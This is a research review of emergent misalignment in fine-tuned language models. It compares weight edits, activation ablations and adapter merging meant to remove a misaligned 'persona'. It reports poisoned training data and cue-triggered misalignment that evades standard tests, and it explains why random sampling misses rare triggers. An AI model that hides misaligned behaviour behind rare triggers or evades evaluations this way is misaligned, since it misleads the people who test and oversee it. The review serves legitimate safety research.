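In one further measurement, Nadaf gave the edited model a trigger prompt without injecting anything, and the margin rose toward misaligned answers. According to the paper's main text, the rise exceeded the 4-nat threshold, but according to its appendix, the margin did not reach it. Nadaf did not test the unedited model with the same prompt, so some or all of the rise may be unrelated to the edit. The result justifies a proper experiment, but it is weak evidence that the persona remained and could be activated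 by a trigger.

The concern is realistic, though, because other interventions have had this effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats. These models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

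An unconditional test uses ordinary questions and produces one overall rate, so it misses behavior that depends on a cue the questions don't contain. Random sampling of real conversations helps little if the cue is rare. If one prompt in a thousand contains the cue and the model misbehaves on 20% of those prompts, a tester would see one bad answer in 5,000 on average and might reasonably dismiss it as noise.

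### Edits that nobody has tried

Nadaf acknowledges that the failed edits tested only one way of choosing what to delete. All three relied on the assumption that the directions in which a persona appears in activations are also the ones to delete from the weight matrices, and the gradient experiment suggests that this assumption is wrong.

A better target may be the directions along which fine-tuning actually changes the weights. Nadaf found eight such directions shared by the weight changes of the medical, financial and sports adapters. In a new fine-tuning run, 17% of the weight change fell within those eight directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance and far more than the 0.3% that the adapter edit subtracted. Nadaf did not run the obvious experiment of subtracting that 17% from a finished model.

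Blocking the same eight directions during training reduced misalignment only modestly. It lowered the broad margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for portraying bad characters fell from 9.3 nats to 3.5, whereas blocking random directions left it at 9.6. Subtracting these directions after training might therefore reduce that margin just as much.

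Another untested approach would calculate which weight changes alter the persona reading in the first place. If $h(\theta)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for weights $\theta$, the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\big(u^{\top}h(\theta)\big)$$

gives the effect of every weight on the component along $u$, including effects that pass through other layers. In the two-number example, it would pick out the early matrix, which the projection formula misses.

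Earlier work on the same Qwen model suggests that a broader edit could do much better on ordinary tests. As Nadaf recounts, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from a misaligned model's own activations and deleted it at every layer, which cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting it at one layer cut them to 4%. The same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. Deleting a direction everywhere in the activations is mathematically equivalent to deleting it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that weight edit should reduce misalignment about as much, although it might only suppress the misalignment rather than remove it. None of Nadaf's edits covered every such matrix in a misaligned model.

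### Replications and contrary results

No one seems to have published a replication of the three weight edits. The results come from a single study by an independent researcher, using one model and one type of fine-tuning. Nadaf recomputed 24 of the main results from the raw data and all of them matched, but more than half of the 3,829 entries in the study's numerical record have never been checked this way.

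The activation experiments have more support. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that deleting a persona direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10% in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. Nadaf reports that they also deleted a persona direction during fine-tuning on insecure code. According to Nadaf, this lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction, and the model kept the coding behavior it had learned. Deleting the direction during fine-tuning may therefore preserve the trained behavior when that behavior is less like giving reckless advice.

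Subtracting a fixed amount of the persona, instead of deleting it, can reverse the effect. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B one. Random pushes did not raise it, and the result held over three training runs at each size. Suppose an activation has a persona component of 3. Deletion sets it to 0 whatever the model does. Subtracting a fixed 5 makes it −2, but training can strengthen the persona until the total is back at 3. If the subtraction then stops, the component is 8. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal to this kind of compensation.

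Drake and Eberstadt also found that the persona isn't always involved. After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights on the same data reduced that rate to 0.3% and moved the activations away from the persona direction. A weight edit aimed at one persona subspace may work on some fine-tuned models but not others.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a shared persona more directly. They extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The medical and financial directions were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Deleting the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but deleting the insecure-code direction from it increased its misalignment.

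Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, Li and colleagues could predict much of the misalignment from how close a test prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73 with distance). Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such pattern. This counts against treating emergent misalignment as a complete change of character, and Nadaf's subspace came from prompts describing a character.

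The two studies are partly compatible. Nadaf's persona subspace included programming, but both experiments on preventing misaligned behavior used advice data, the kind for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. Nadaf did not test whether deleting the subspace prevents misalignment from insecure code.

Other run-time interventions have removed much more than 36% of the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested single features, which are narrower than a whole subspace. Strengthening a safety-related feature that bad training had weakened lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a medical version of Llama, and from 20.7% to 2.5% in a medical version of Qwen. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that were best at causing misalignment in a normal model did not repair the misaligned models in any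 of the three training fields. A direction that can produce a behavior is apparently not always the right one to delete. This fits Nadaf's finding that a subspace able to cause 45% misalignment accounted for only about a third of the misalignment after training.

### Why merging worked on the same models

Zhou and Rodolà studied the same medical and financial adapters for Qwen2.5-14B. When they merged the medical adapter equally with a benign partner, about 1% of the medical model's broad misalignment remained. Nearly all of it remained after Nadaf's subtraction. The results don't conflict, because an equal merge halves the whole misaligned weight change without having to locate the misalignment, while the subtraction removes 0.3% of that change.

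The benign partner's skills may not matter much either. Zhou and Rodolà saw the same general pattern when they merged the adapters with random weight changes, and when they scaled the adapters down without any partner. Dilution weakens everything the fine-tuning added, so useful skills in the same adapter weaken too. A targeted edit would preserve those skills if somebody could identify the right target.

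The two methods were also tested differently. Zhou and Rodolà had a judge score written answers but did not use doses or a trigger prompt, while Nadaf tested the weight edits with doses and a trigger prompt but no judged answers. In partly diluted merges, the bad advice in the trained field outlasted the broad misalignment, so a cue from that field would be the natural trigger to try. It is still unknown whether bringing the misalignment back in the equal merge takes as large a dose as producing it in the original Qwen model.
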